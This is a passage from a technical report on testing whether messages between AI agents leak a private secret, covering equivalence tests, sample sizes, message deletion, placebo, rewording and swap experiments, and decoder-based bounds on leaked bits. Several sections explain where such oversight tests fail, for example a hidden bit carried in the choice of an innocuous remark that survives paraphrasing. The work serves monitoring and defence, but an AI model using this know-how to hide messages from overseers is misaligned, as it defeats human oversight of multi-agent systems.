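Dropping one side of the test reduces the number of trials needed, because chance can then make it fail at only one end. The multiplier is therefore 1.645 + 0.84, which Singh used for the two-sided case. For example, a decoder might guess a fair private bit, with a decoder advantage of 0.05 as the margin. If the messages carry no information about the bit, about 620 trials give an 80% chance that the upper bound on the success rate falls below 55%.

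With those 620 trials, the tester can list the possible verdicts in advance. At 331 correct guesses or more, the ordinary one-sided test detects a leak. At 320 or fewer, the upper bound is below 55%, so the decoder's advantage is smaller than the margin. Between 321 and 330, the data support neither conclusion and the tester needs more trials. In larger samples, both conclusions can be true at once. A decoder that is right in 51.5% of 5,000 trials is significantly better than chance, so there is a leak, but its upper bound of about 52.7% puts the leak below the margin.

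The argument that only the upper bound matters applies to leakage itself, but a particular decoder's accuracy can fall below chance. If a decoder guesses a fair bit correctly only 40% of the time, reversing its guesses gives 60% accuracy. A tester who looked only at the upper bound on the decoder's accuracy would miss this leak. The tester can catch it by letting the decoder learn which symbol stands for which bit from a separate set of messages, then testing it on new ones.

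### Exact bounds and the rule of three

The formulas so far fail when the event of interest is rare. Suppose an executor always acts the same way on the same message. A tester rewords 300 messages without changing their meaning, and the executor's action never changes. The observed rate of changes is 0, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, so the confidence interval has no width. Such an interval implies that rewording never changes the action, which 300 trials cannot prove.

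The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1934, avoids this problem by using the exact probabilities of the counts. For k events in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer events would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials contain the event. A computer can solve this equation for any k. Because counts are whole numbers, the bound usually exceeds the true rate slightly more than 95% of the time.

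With no events, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*: if an event never happens in n trials, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For the 300 reworded messages, the bound is about 1%. One change would have raised it to about 1.6%, and two changes to about 2.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a change. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

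The rule assumes independent trials, so 300 rewordings of messages about the same few faults would count as far fewer than 300 trials. It also assumes that the tester notices every event. If the test finds only 80% of planted events, finding none in 300 trials bounds the true rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. That adjustment works only if real events are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

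The choice of margin can decide the result. The 50-episode experiment fails with a margin of 5 points, but the same data would pass with a margin of 16. A developer who wants to pass benefits from a wide margin, so the overseer or whoever would suffer the harm should choose it. The developer should not be able to change it after seeing the results.

The best basis for a margin is the harm that an undetected effect could do. Lakens bases equivalence bounds on the smallest effect size of interest and recommends setting them before the study. The harm from a leak depends on the secret as well as on the number of bits. If one well-chosen bit can cause most of the harm, as Schroeder de Witt argues, an overseer can't use one margin for everything an agent knows. A leak of a hundredth of a bit per message might be acceptable for a customer's time zone but not for the fact that the customer is suing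 the company.

Researchers who can't say how large an effect would matter often borrow a margin from earlier studies. *Vocabulary Learning During Reading*, a study of two ways to learn words, set its margin at 0.42 standard deviations, the lower end of the confidence interval from a meta-analysis. The brain-stimulation study used the "small telescopes" rule, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. Both methods are reasonable for checking whether a published effect holds up, but they are poor choices for leakage because neither bases the margin on harm. Under the small-telescopes rule, a smaller original study also produces a wider margin, so a weak first test for leaks would make the next one easier to pass.

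Testers may also be tempted to widen the margin to fit their budget, because cutting it from 5 points to 1 raises the required sample from about 1,100 episodes per arm to about 27,000. Singh suggests three honest options for a tester who can't afford the planned sample: run more items, widen the margin and report it, or report the difference and its interval without claiming equivalence.

If each new version of a planner only has to match the previous one to within 5 points, ten updates could add up to a change of almost 50 points. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference prevents this.

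### Margins fixed beforehand and margins read from the data

Instead of choosing a margin, a researcher can report the smallest one that the data would pass:

tightest margin = |d| + 1.645 · SE

The tightest margin at which an experiment can pass is the distance from zero to the farther end of its 90% interval. For the 50-episode experiment, it is 2 + 13.4, or about 15 points. Every experiment has such a margin, so passing at it is no achievement. It is still a valid upper confidence bound, and an overseer can compare it with a limit chosen on other grounds.

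Two papers from 2026 report such margins. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can tell when an experimenter has altered their internal computation. The measure was the probability that a model scores an altered run higher than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so 50% means guessing. Over 11,216 paired trials, this probability was about 50.07%, and the tightest margin was 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara chose this approach because an ordinary test with so many trials can flag an effect too small to matter, and because reporting the tightest margin means the researcher doesn't choose the threshold.

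The 0.15-point bound is very tight, but it applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers. One model gave the same answer in every trial that could be scored, and this lack of variation helps make the bound narrow. The model's confidence in that answer did vary, and it distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 64.7%. That is almost 15 points above chance, about a hundred times the bound. A leak test could fail in the same way if it tightly bounded one feature of the messages while information passed through another.

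Zhang and Yang also took their margins from the data in their study of replacement graders. They call these margins "exclusion bounds" and say they do not claim equivalence. For example, giving both versions of the grader the same background facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with a bound of 0.14. Their replication on 33 proposals had a bound of 0.43. They consider that result inconclusive because the bound is larger than any margin a researcher could defend.

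Treating a number from the data as a standard causes problems, as it did in Singh's own audit. The plan set a margin of 2 points, under which 1 of 12 claims had too little data. Singh then used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, and the count rose to 5. Excluding one claim for another reason lowered the count to 4, where it stood for ten days after publication. Singh later withdrew these margins because no one had adopted the measured differences as tolerances, and the final count was 1 of 11.

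Fixing the margin beforehand avoids this and lets the researcher plan the sample size. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* set its limit for a negligible correlation at ±0.15 before the study and calculated the sample size from it. A leak test can do the same and also report the tightest margin at which it would have passed. If the preset margin is 5 points and the tightest is 2, an overseer who requires 3 can use the result without a new experiment.

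### The Bayesian alternative

Overseers often want to know the probability that the effect lies inside the margin. TOST and confidence bounds don't give that probability, but Bayesian methods do, by combining the data with a prior, which describes what someone believed before the experiment. For the 50-episode example, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives a probability of about 45% that the true change is smaller than 5 points. This is more informative than "not shown", but it doesn't support a claim of equivalence either.

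With the same kind of prior, no events in 300 trials gives a 95% limit of about 1%, which matches the rule of three. But the limit depends on the prior, so a developer whose prior was worth another 300 clean trials would get a limit of 0.5% from the same data. A test for leaks therefore needs a prior that the overseer accepts in advance, for the same reason that it needs an agreed margin.

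## Experiments that replace, reword or remove messages

An equivalence test can bound how much an executor's behaviour changes when a tester alters the messages it receives. What that bound shows about hidden information depends on the type of alteration. The tester can delete a message, swap it for another, replace it with neutral text or reword it. Each of these removes something different, and none directly measures what the message carries.

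### Signalling and listening

Researchers met this problem in agents that invent their own codes. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that messages change the receiving agent's behaviour. Perturbation experiments test for listening, but leakage is a form of signalling, because it concerns what information messages carry about the private state.

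Lowe and colleagues found a case in which agents signalled even though no other agent listened. They trained pairs of agents on games in which both saw a new random table of payoffs each round, exchanged symbols and then chose actions. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202 nats, or about 0.29 bits. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The mutual information was still 0.198 nats, although the messages could no longer influence anything.

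The signal was a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the message carried information about the action. With separate networks for the two choices, the figure fell to 0.028. Changing the messages had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of test games with the smallest payoff table and in more than 99% with the largest.

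A perturbation test on these agents would find almost no effect on the receiver, regardless of the number of trials, yet a decoder could still predict the sender's next move from its messages. The receiver may start to use this signal after an update, and other agents may read the same log.

A test can also miss listening that does occur. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. Suppose there are two equally likely types, and the first agent tells the second which type was ordered. The second approves the order if that type arrived. If a tester changed every message to name the other type, every decision would flip, but the approval rate would stay at 50%, so comparing approval rates would miss the listening. Lowe and colleagues identified the same flaw in an existing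 measure of listening that averages over situations before it compares messages. A tester can avoid it by running each task with both messages and counting how many decisions change.

### The audit of latent messages

Nobody can reword a latent message, since it consists of vectors and not words, but a tester can replace it. Zhang and Emu intercept the message after the sender has produced it and before the receiver takes it in, and keep the receiver's prompt, weights and decoding method fixed. They compare four settings:

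- no message
- the *current-example message*, which the sender produced for the question at hand
- an *other-example message*, which the same sender produced for a different question of similar length
- a *self-generated message*, which the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation

From these settings they build five measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
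|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | Current message and a fact about the sender | Whether the message encodes that fact |
| Positive listening | Current message and no message | Whether a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | Current and other-example messages | Whether it matters to the predictions which message arrives |
| Content-attributable gain | Current and other-example messages | Whether content about this question raises accuracy |
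| Self-substitution gap | Current and self-generated messages | Whether a separate sender raises accuracy |

Positive signalling is the measure closest to leakage. Zhang and Emu mainly look for information about whether the sender's own answer was correct. Their method estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, so a low estimate would not put an upper limit on the leak. They published results for the other four measures but no estimate of signalling.

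The results count only if three checks pass. When the software masks the message, the difference between current and other-example messages must shrink to the numerical noise seen in identical runs. When the tester puts the current message in the other-example slot, the difference must be exactly zero. Restoring every component of the current message must restore its full effect. These checks catch faults in the software that swaps the messages, but they don't show that the audit could detect a small effect, so the tester still needs to plant a small leak.

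The two accuracy comparisons add up exactly to the overall effect of the channel:

(current − none) = (other − none) + (current − other)

Zhang and Emu applied the audit to Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The effects on accuracy, in percentage points, were:

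| Benchmark and model | Overall effect | Other-example message against none | Current message against other-example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the top row, a message about the wrong question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17 of those points. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. Deleting messages removes both the disruption and the useful content, so the two effects nearly cancel and accuracy changes by 1 point. A tester who only deleted messages might have concluded that the receiver hardly used them.

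The 5.17-point gain is still hard to interpret. Part of it could come from avoiding harm, since a message about another question may mislead the receiver. The content helped, but the self-substitution gap gives no sign that it had to come from another agent. On the same benchmark, the 4B model did about as well with a message it had produced itself (the sender's was 2 points worse, with an interval that includes zero).

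On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.5 to 20), but only 1.88 points higher than with a message about a different problem. So its own message did about 8 points worse than a message about the wrong problem. That may be mostly chance, because the test used 40 problems and ran each once.

### How much data a 1-point margin needs

Zhang and Emu set a margin of ±1 point for calling an effect negligible. None of the intervals they display for the content-attributable gain or the self-substitution gap lies inside it. With their sample sizes, this was almost inevitable. If 20% of pairs end differently, the TOST formula for paired runs gives

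n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · 0.20 / 0.01² ≈ 17,000 pairs

The audit had between 40 and 300 runs per combination of model and benchmark, with the 300 coming from 100 questions run with three random seeds each. Even 300 independent pairs would give 80% power only for a margin of about 7.6 points, and 40 pairs would give it only for a margin of about 21 points. Zhang and Emu averaged the results of four other-example messages per run, which reduces the noise somewhat but not nearly enough to make up for the small number of runs.

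The 20% is a plausible assumption. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* reports that, across 20 combinations of receiver and benchmark, showing a text message instead of hiding it changed between 6% and 25% of answers from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. At those rates, a 1-point margin would require between about 5,100 and 21,400 pairs.

The same experiments show that the effects of text messages can also cancel out. When receivers had their own evidence, showing them the message changed accuracy by −0.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3. That average would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Yet in one combination the message corrected 29 of 120 answers and made 1 wrong, while in another it corrected 4 of 150 and made 23 wrong. Testers therefore need a margin for the share of outcomes that change as well as for the average.

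### Real, hidden and placebo messages

Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so deleting a message can make the receiving agent fail even if the message carried nothing useful. Replacing the message with a placebo, meaning neutral text in the same format, keeps the input looking normal.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* compares all three conditions in simulated office work. Upstream agents complete their part of a task once, and the software freezes the resulting message. The executor then receives this message, no message or a placebo. Because the message is frozen, random variation in the upstream work can't cause a difference between the conditions.

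The executor chooses one of three scripts: check the prerequisite and then act, act directly, or do nothing. The software runs that choice in two versions of the task that differ in one fact, such as whether a manager has approved the action. Acting directly can be harmless in the benign version but break a rule in the risky one. Fixed rules score the outcome, so no language model has to judge it.

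The main experiment used 48 tasks that the executor could complete safely with local information. Four models attempted each task five times, which gave 960 matched sets of runs. The results for teams of four agents were:

| | Real message | Placebo | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, risky version | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Task success, benign version | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

The real message raised violations by 20.3 points compared with no message, and by 16.4 points (interval 13.1 to 19.5) compared with the placebo. About 4 points of the first difference therefore came from having any text in that position. The placebo also raised success by 10 points, although it contained no information about the task. A receiver can evidently respond to a message that carries no signal, so a leak test based on deleting messages could raise a false alarm.

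The particular words of a placebo message could themselves affect the result. A follow-up experiment tried neutral messages with different vocabularies, and each lowered violations by 18.8 points compared with the original messages, which makes this explanation less likely.

### A positive control and a noise floor

In 12 other tasks, the executor could not act safely without a lookup route that only the upstream agents had. It completed 88.7% of runs safely with the real message and 14.6% with the message hidden, a difference of 74.2 points (interval 66.7 to 81.2). With the placebo, it completed only 22.1% safely. With a message that gave the wrong route, it completed 1 run out of 240 safely.

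These tasks are the experiment's positive control, but a test that detects a 74-point effect may still miss a leak with a 5-point effect. The 240 runs also cover only 12 tasks. The exact test reported for the control gives a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 12 tasks can produce.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* also measured how often the executor changes its action when its input stays the same. Of 192 unaltered prompts that were each run three times, 14 (7.3%) produced different actions. When three runs disagree, at least two of the three possible pairs differ, so two runs of the same prompt produced different actions in roughly 5% to 7% of cases.

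Replacing only the label that told the executor who had sent the message changed the action in 60 of 959 cases, or 6.3%. The reruns show that chance alone would produce this many changes, so the result isn't evidence that the label matters. Violations fell by 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, so the data rule out an average effect of 2 points.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* reports a similar experiment with equivalence tests. Relabelling a teammate's message as the output of an unverified tool, or removing the label, did not significantly change how often receivers copied the message's mistakes. On one benchmark, most comparisons for two of the receivers passed an equivalence test at ±5 points. On another, with only 8 to 15 usable items, most comparisons were inconclusive.

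The overall violation figures in *SwarmSafe-Delta* also combine opposite effects. An exploratory analysis sorted the upstream messages by what they recommended. When they recommended acting directly, 218 of 219 runs broke the rule, compared with 21 when the executor saw neutral text instead. When they recommended checking first, none of 713 runs broke the rule, compared with 39 with neutral text.

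Direct action made up about 23% of the recommendations. If it had made up about 6% and the executors had responded in the same way, the harm and the protection would have cancelled out and the average would have shown no effect. A null result from one mix of messages may therefore not hold for another, so testers should use messages like those the agents will send in practice.

### What a null shows under each change

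The table below assumes a test with enough data to support a tight bound. In every row, the message may also carry a signal that the receiver ignores.

| Change to the message | What a null shows | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The measured behaviour hardly depends on receiving a message | Effects that cancel; information that also arrives another way |
| Replace it with a placebo | The behaviour hardly depends on the content, as long as some text is there | Effects that cancel; information that also arrives another way |
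| Swap in a message from another episode | The behaviour hardly depends on content specific to this episode | A secret that is the same in every episode |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | The behaviour hardly depends on the features that the rewording changed | Signals in the meaning; features that survive the rewording |

Swapping in a message from another episode can't detect a leak if the secret is the same in every episode. For example, if a planner always leaks the same password, the replacement message leaks it too. A placebo message from outside the system would remove the password.

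All four tests need proof that the altered message arrived. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran multi-agent systems more than 29,000 times, sometimes without faults and sometimes with an attempt to lose, delay or corrupt a message. They compared each message as sent with the message as delivered, and counted only the 15,882 faults that had reached the receiving end. Some runs stopped before the targeted message was due, and including those would have overstated how often faults had no effect. Runs without faults passed through the same software, so the software could not explain a difference between the two kinds of run.

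Their results also show why a message may have carried information even if deleting it has no measurable effect. With communication faults, teams in a flat arrangement still completed 53.0% of their tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed 3.3% and 3.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the difference to another path that still carried the evidence in the flat teams. The gap was widest at the last handover, where one agent passes evidence to the agent that checks or decides. When that message went missing in administrative tasks, flat teams succeeded in at least 94% of runs and the other teams in none.

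A receiver may also be unable to use what it gets. Chu and Shen sent an agent a compactly encoded table of 1,024 entries and asked it to look one up. The whole table arrived in every case, but the agent answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they raised the limit on its reasoning from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens (the units in which language models process text), it answered all 25 correctly. If a perturbation test finds no effect, that result therefore applies only to the reasoning limit used in the test, and a developer who raises the limit needs to repeat the test.

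### What rewording leaves untouched

Rewording is the most direct of these tests for signals in phrasing, but it can't detect a signal in the choice of what to say. Suppose the planner names the correct route and adds one of two remarks, "check the power supply" or "check the network cable", both of which are good advice for any fault. If the planner picks the remark according to the private bit, every faithful paraphrase preserves the signal. An overseer can fully understand the remark without noticing that it depends on the bit.

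Splitting the message into its meaning C and its wording W makes the limit exact. The leakage is then the sum of two parts:

I(S; C, W | A) = I(S; C | A) + I(S; W | A, C)

As before, S is the private state and A is the authorised content. The first term on the right-hand side is what the choice of meaning reveals beyond the authorised content. The second is what the wording adds for someone who already knows the meaning. A perfect rewording chooses new words using only the meaning, so the wording term falls to zero and the meaning term stays the same. In the example, the meaning term is 1 bit before and after rewording. The same is true of the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. In Schroeder de Witt's retelling, the service program could hide the customer's data in the exact amount owed, which rephrasing the bill would not change.

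In practice, rewording can change a message too little or too much. If it changes too little, a signal may survive in features such as the order of items or the length of the message. Testers can check for this by planting a known signal in each such feature, rewording the messages and running a decoder on the result. The decoder should do no better than chance, with an upper bound below the margin.

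Rewording a message can change its meaning even when most of the words stay the same. In one experiment in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, an editing model changed only the final answer and at most one supporting sentence. The edited messages overlapped with the originals by about 97% on average. On one benchmark, the edits turned 12 of one receiver's 48 correct answers wrong, and 13 of another's 51.

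The same edit had almost no effect on database tasks, where three receivers changed 1 of 33, 0 of 38 and 0 of 42 answers. Even 0 changes in 42 answers rules out only change rates above about 7%.

### What rewording costs

None of these experiments rewords the agents' messages while keeping their meaning, so they don't directly measure how much rewording would reduce task performance. The nearest evidence comes from a follow-up in *SwarmSafe-Delta* that paraphrased the policy the executor had to obey. Hiding the upstream message then lowered violations by 19.3 points, close to the 18.6 points measured with the original policy on a larger set. That suggests the executors tolerated one kind of paraphrase, but the follow-up didn't reword the agents' messages.

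Even a few rewording errors could noticeably lower the success rate in long episodes. Suppose that rewording corrupts 1% of messages, an episode has ten messages, and a single corrupted message makes the episode fail. About 90.4% of episodes then have no corrupted messages, so a success rate of 80% falls to about 72%. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin would usually fail even if the original wording had carried no hidden signal. Conversely, if the original wording misled the executor, removing it could offset the harm from corrupted messages and make the test pass.

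A control can separate these causes. The tester uses the same tool to reword messages from the coin-flipping planner, whose extra symbol carries no information. Any loss in that group comes from the rewording itself, so the tester subtracts it from the loss for the agents under test. This assumes that the tool makes the same errors on both planners' messages.

The correction also requires more data, because the difference between two measured changes has about twice the variance of a single change. Each planner therefore needs about twice as many pairs. If 10% of pairs end differently and the margin is 5 points, each planner needs about 680 pairs instead of about 340, or about 2,700 episodes in total.

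### Swapping messages with the same authorised content

A more careful swap can test the choice of meaning and the wording together. The tester exchanges the messages for two faults that belong on the same route, one from a customer with a legal dispute and one from a customer without. The executor still receives the correct route, but the remark, the order of items and the closing phrase now come from a message written for the other value of the private bit. If the executor's treatment of the two customers changes after the swap by more than it varies between identical reruns, the executor was using something beyond the route.

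Zhang and Emu matched their replacement messages only by approximate length, so swapping them in also removed legitimate content about the question. Matching on the authorised content avoids this, but suitable pairs may be hard to find. If a real message names a file or an error code that the executor needs, the replacement has to name the same one.

The choice of replacement also affects statistical power. If the tester picks at random among messages with the same route, half of the replacements come from a customer with the same private bit and carry the same signal. This halves the average effect, which can quadruple the number of pairs needed. Always choosing a replacement with the opposite bit avoids this loss, but the tester has to know the private bit behind every message. A tester who knows the bits can also have a decoder predict them from the messages, which tests for signalling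 even when the executor does not respond to the signal.

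## Measuring leaked bits in trials where the tester sets the secret

A tester can find out what information messages carry, whether or not the executor uses it, by choosing the private state and then trying to recover that state from the messages.

### How the trials work

In the fault-routing example, the tester takes five steps:

1. Take a record of a fault and set its private bit by flipping a coin, leaving the rest of the record unchanged.
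2. Start the planner afresh, let it read the record, and save everything the executor can observe, including the message and its arrival time.
3. Repeat with new records until there are enough trials.
4. Train one or more decoders on some of the trials, showing them both the messages and the private bits.
5. Have the decoders guess the bits behind the remaining messages, and count the correct guesses.

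The coin flip makes the private bit independent of everything else in the record. In real records, legal disputes might be more common among customers with severe faults, and a decoder could then beat chance just by reading the route. After a coin flip, a decoder can beat chance only by using something that the bit changed. The flip also ensures that the authorised content carries no information about the bit as long as the planner names the correct route, so I(S; M | A) equals I(S; M) and the tester can measure the simpler quantity.

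These trials measure leakage regardless of intent. A planner might write more formally whenever a record mentions a dispute, and this would count as leakage even if the planner did not intend to inform the executor.

Testers need to score a decoder on messages it wasn't trained on, because it can memorise its training messages. A nearest-neighbour decoder, for example, guesses the bit that belonged to the most similar training message. On its training messages it would be right every time, since each message is most similar to itself.

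Related messages also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. All ten messages in an episode may share one private bit. If some of them are in the training set and others are in the test set, a decoder could learn to match a file name from that episode to the bit, which would look like a leak. The opposite error can occur when a tester runs every record twice, once with each value of the bit. If the two versions end up on different sides, the training message most similar to a test message is often its other version, which has the opposite bit, so the decoder scores far below chance. Keeping each record on one side prevents both errors. All messages that follow the same coin flip count as one trial.

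### From a success rate to bits

The best possible decoder's success rate limits how many bits the messages can leak. Suppose the private bit is fair and this decoder is right with probability 1/2 + e, where e is its decoder advantage. For each message m, let q(m) be the probability of the likelier value of the bit, given that message. The best decoder always guesses this value, so the average of q(m) is 1/2 + e.

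The uncertainty that remains after reading m is h(q(m)), where

h(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

The bit had 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the leakage is 1 minus the average of h(q(m)). Between q = 1/2 and q = 1, the function h falls from 1 to 0 along a curve that bulges upwards. This shape gives two limits:

- The average of h over many messages is at most the value of h at their average q, which is h(1/2 + e). The leakage is therefore at least 1 − h(1/2 + e).
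- The curve never falls below the straight line between its ends, 2(1 − q). The average of that line is 1 − 2e, so the leakage is at most 2e.

Together, they give

1 − h(1/2 + e) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ 2e

For small e, the left-hand side is about 2.9e².

Another measure, *min-entropy leakage*, describes how much a message improves the best single guess. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the success rate with the message and the success rate without it. If a message raises the success rate for a fair bit from 1/2 to 1/2 + e, the leakage is log₂(1 + 2e).

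| Best decoder's success rate | e | Mutual information, at least | Mutual information, at most | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.0003 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.029 bits |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.007 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.138 bits |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.029 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.263 bits |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.189 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.585 bits |

At a success rate of 51%, the upper limit on mutual information is about 70 times the lower one, because a success rate doesn't show how the evidence is spread across messages. For example, a decoder scores 55% against the control planner described earlier, which copies the private bit in 10% of messages. If nothing distinguishes the messages that carry the copied bit, every message is equally weak evidence and the leak is 0.007 bits per message. If only those messages begin with a particular greeting, the decoder still scores 55%, but one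 message in ten reveals the whole bit, so the leak is 0.1 bits per message.

### Which figure to report

A developer who claims that a leak is small should use the upper limit, 2e, unless there is evidence about how the leak is spread. With 620 scored trials and at most 320 correct guesses, the exact bound on the success rate puts e below 0.05, so the limit on leakage is 0.1 bits per message. Lowering that limit to 0.01 bits requires e below 0.005 and about 62,000 scored trials, and lowering it to 0.001 bits requires about 6.2 million trials. These limits assume that the tested decoder is about as good as the best possible one, because a weaker decoder recovers only part of the leaked information.

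A claim that a leak exists should rest on the lower limit. This limit holds for any decoder, since a better one could only reveal more leakage. If a decoder's true success rate is at least 55%, the messages leak at least 0.007 bits on average.

A tester can raise the lower limit by having the decoder give probabilities instead of guesses. Apart from sampling error, the leakage is at least 1 plus the average of log₂ p over unseen messages, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the true bit. For the planner that marks its copied messages, a good decoder gives probability 1 to the true bit in a tenth of messages and 1/2 in the rest. This yields a lower limit of 0.1 bits, which is the full leak, while the success rate alone yields only 0.007 bits.

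Min-entropy leakage suits a secret that an attacker has one chance to guess, while mutual information suits one that the attacker can keep guessing (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, *F-BLEAU*, 2019). Min-entropy leakage also extends easily to secrets with more than two values. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, for example, the agents passed a confidential value with 98.8% accuracy. If its four possible values were equally likely, the min-entropy leakage was log₂(0.988 / 0.25), or 1.98 of the 2 possible bits.

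However, min-entropy leakage can be zero even when messages are informative, if some values of the secret are much more common than others. Suppose 10% of customers have legal disputes. One message in ten has a certain closing phrase, and 40% of those messages concern a customer with a dispute. "No dispute" is still the best guess for every message, so the decoder gains no advantage. But a dispute is four times as likely when the phrase appears as it is overall, and the mutual information is about 0.05 bits. Testers therefore have a good reason to set the bit with a fair coin, even if disputes are rare in practice.

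### Why counting messages overstates the leak

A tester can also estimate mutual information without a decoder, by counting how often each message occurs with each private state and putting the observed frequencies into the formula. This *plug-in estimate* is too high on average. If a planner chooses its symbols by coin flip, the true mutual information is zero, but in a finite sample the symbols will rarely be spread exactly evenly across the private bits. The formula turns any unevenness into a positive number, so the errors can't cancel out across samples.

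With K possible private states, J possible messages and n trials, the average excess when nothing leaks is about

bias ≈ (K − 1)(J − 1) / (2n · ln 2) bits

The factor ln 2 converts the result from natural logarithms to bits. For one private bit, one two-valued symbol and 100 trials, the bias is 0.0072 bits. That is as large as the true leak from the control planner with unmarked copies, so a tester who ignored the bias could not tell a clean planner from a leaking one.

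*Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* (Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, 2010) turned this formula into a procedure for testing real systems. The tester runs the system with random secrets, calculates the plug-in estimate and subtracts the bias, reporting zero if the result is negative. The tester then checks whether the uncorrected estimate is within the range that chance would produce with no leak. That range comes from a chi-squared distribution with (K − 1)(J − 1) degrees of freedom. If the estimate is within the range, the tester reports an interval from zero to an upper limit, and otherwise an interval around the corrected estimate.

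They tried this on Mixminion, a relay that hides who is emailing whom by collecting messages and forwarding them in an order unrelated to their arrival. The secret was one of six possible arrival orders for three test messages. After 1,000 runs, the uncorrected estimate was 0.023 bits. The formula predicts a bias of about 0.018 bits even from a perfect relay, and the estimate was well within the limit for zero leakage. A larger experiment recorded the size and number of packets as well as their order. It produced 436 distinct outputs in 10,000 runs, and the 95% interval for the leakage was 0 to 0.0414 bits.

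Chatzikokolakis and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of lost anonymity. The upper end of their interval is more useful to an overseer, but it doesn't bound the *capacity* they were estimating. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of secrets could produce, so it would cover users whose habits the tester doesn't know. The interval applies to the mutual information under one estimated distribution, which can be lower than the capacity. The researchers left an upper bound on the capacity for later work.

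They also proposed a way to distinguish zero leakage from a very small leak, which no single estimate can do. The tester repeats the analysis 40 times and examines how much the estimates vary. As the sample size n grows, their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n² if there is no leak, but only 1/n if there is one. A large enough sample can therefore distinguish any given leak from zero, but smaller leaks need larger samples.

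All these calculations need many more trials than there are combinations of secret and message, which is rarely possible with free text. If a planner writes 1,000 messages and no two are identical, each message occurs with only one value of the private bit, so the plug-in estimate is the full 1 bit. The correction subtracts 0.72 bits, which leaves an apparent leak of 0.28 bits even if the planner leaks nothing.

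One solution is to count only a few features of each message, such as its length, grouped into broad ranges, or the order of two items. Reducing a message to features can remove information about the secret but never add any, so the estimate may miss a leak in the features the tester left out. Another solution is to use a decoder that generalises from similar messages.

### Tools that estimate leakage from trial runs

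leakiEst, one of several tools that security researchers have built for such measurements, finds the no-leak range by creating data with no leak instead of using a formula. As Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic explain in *User Manual for leakiEst v.1.4*, the tool shuffles the secrets among the observations, which destroys any real link between them. It then recalculates the estimate for the shuffled data and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting estimates. Estimates from shuffled data have the same upward bias as estimates from real data with no leak, so the threshold should be compared with the uncorrected estimate.

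In one of the manual's examples, some electronic passports took a different time to reply when someone replayed a message from one of their own earlier sessions. This made it possible to track their owners. For a German passport, leakiEst estimated that the reply time revealed 0.98 of 1 bit about whether it was the same passport. The threshold from shuffled data was 0.0125 bits. After researchers added delays to hide the difference, the estimate fell to 0.1524 bits and the threshold rose to 0.2744, so the tool reported "No leak detected". But this threshold is about 22 times the earlier one, and the test could easily have missed a leak of a tenth of a bit.

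A verdict can mislead when an observation has many possible values. In another example, the secret is whether a piece of JavaScript code is malicious, and one observation is the size of the script. The threshold from shuffled data was 0.853 bits, although the secret contains at most 1 bit. leakiEst labelled the feature "ZERO LEAK", but it also printed a corrected estimate of 0.147 bits, with an interval from 0.137 to 0.157, which contradicts the label.

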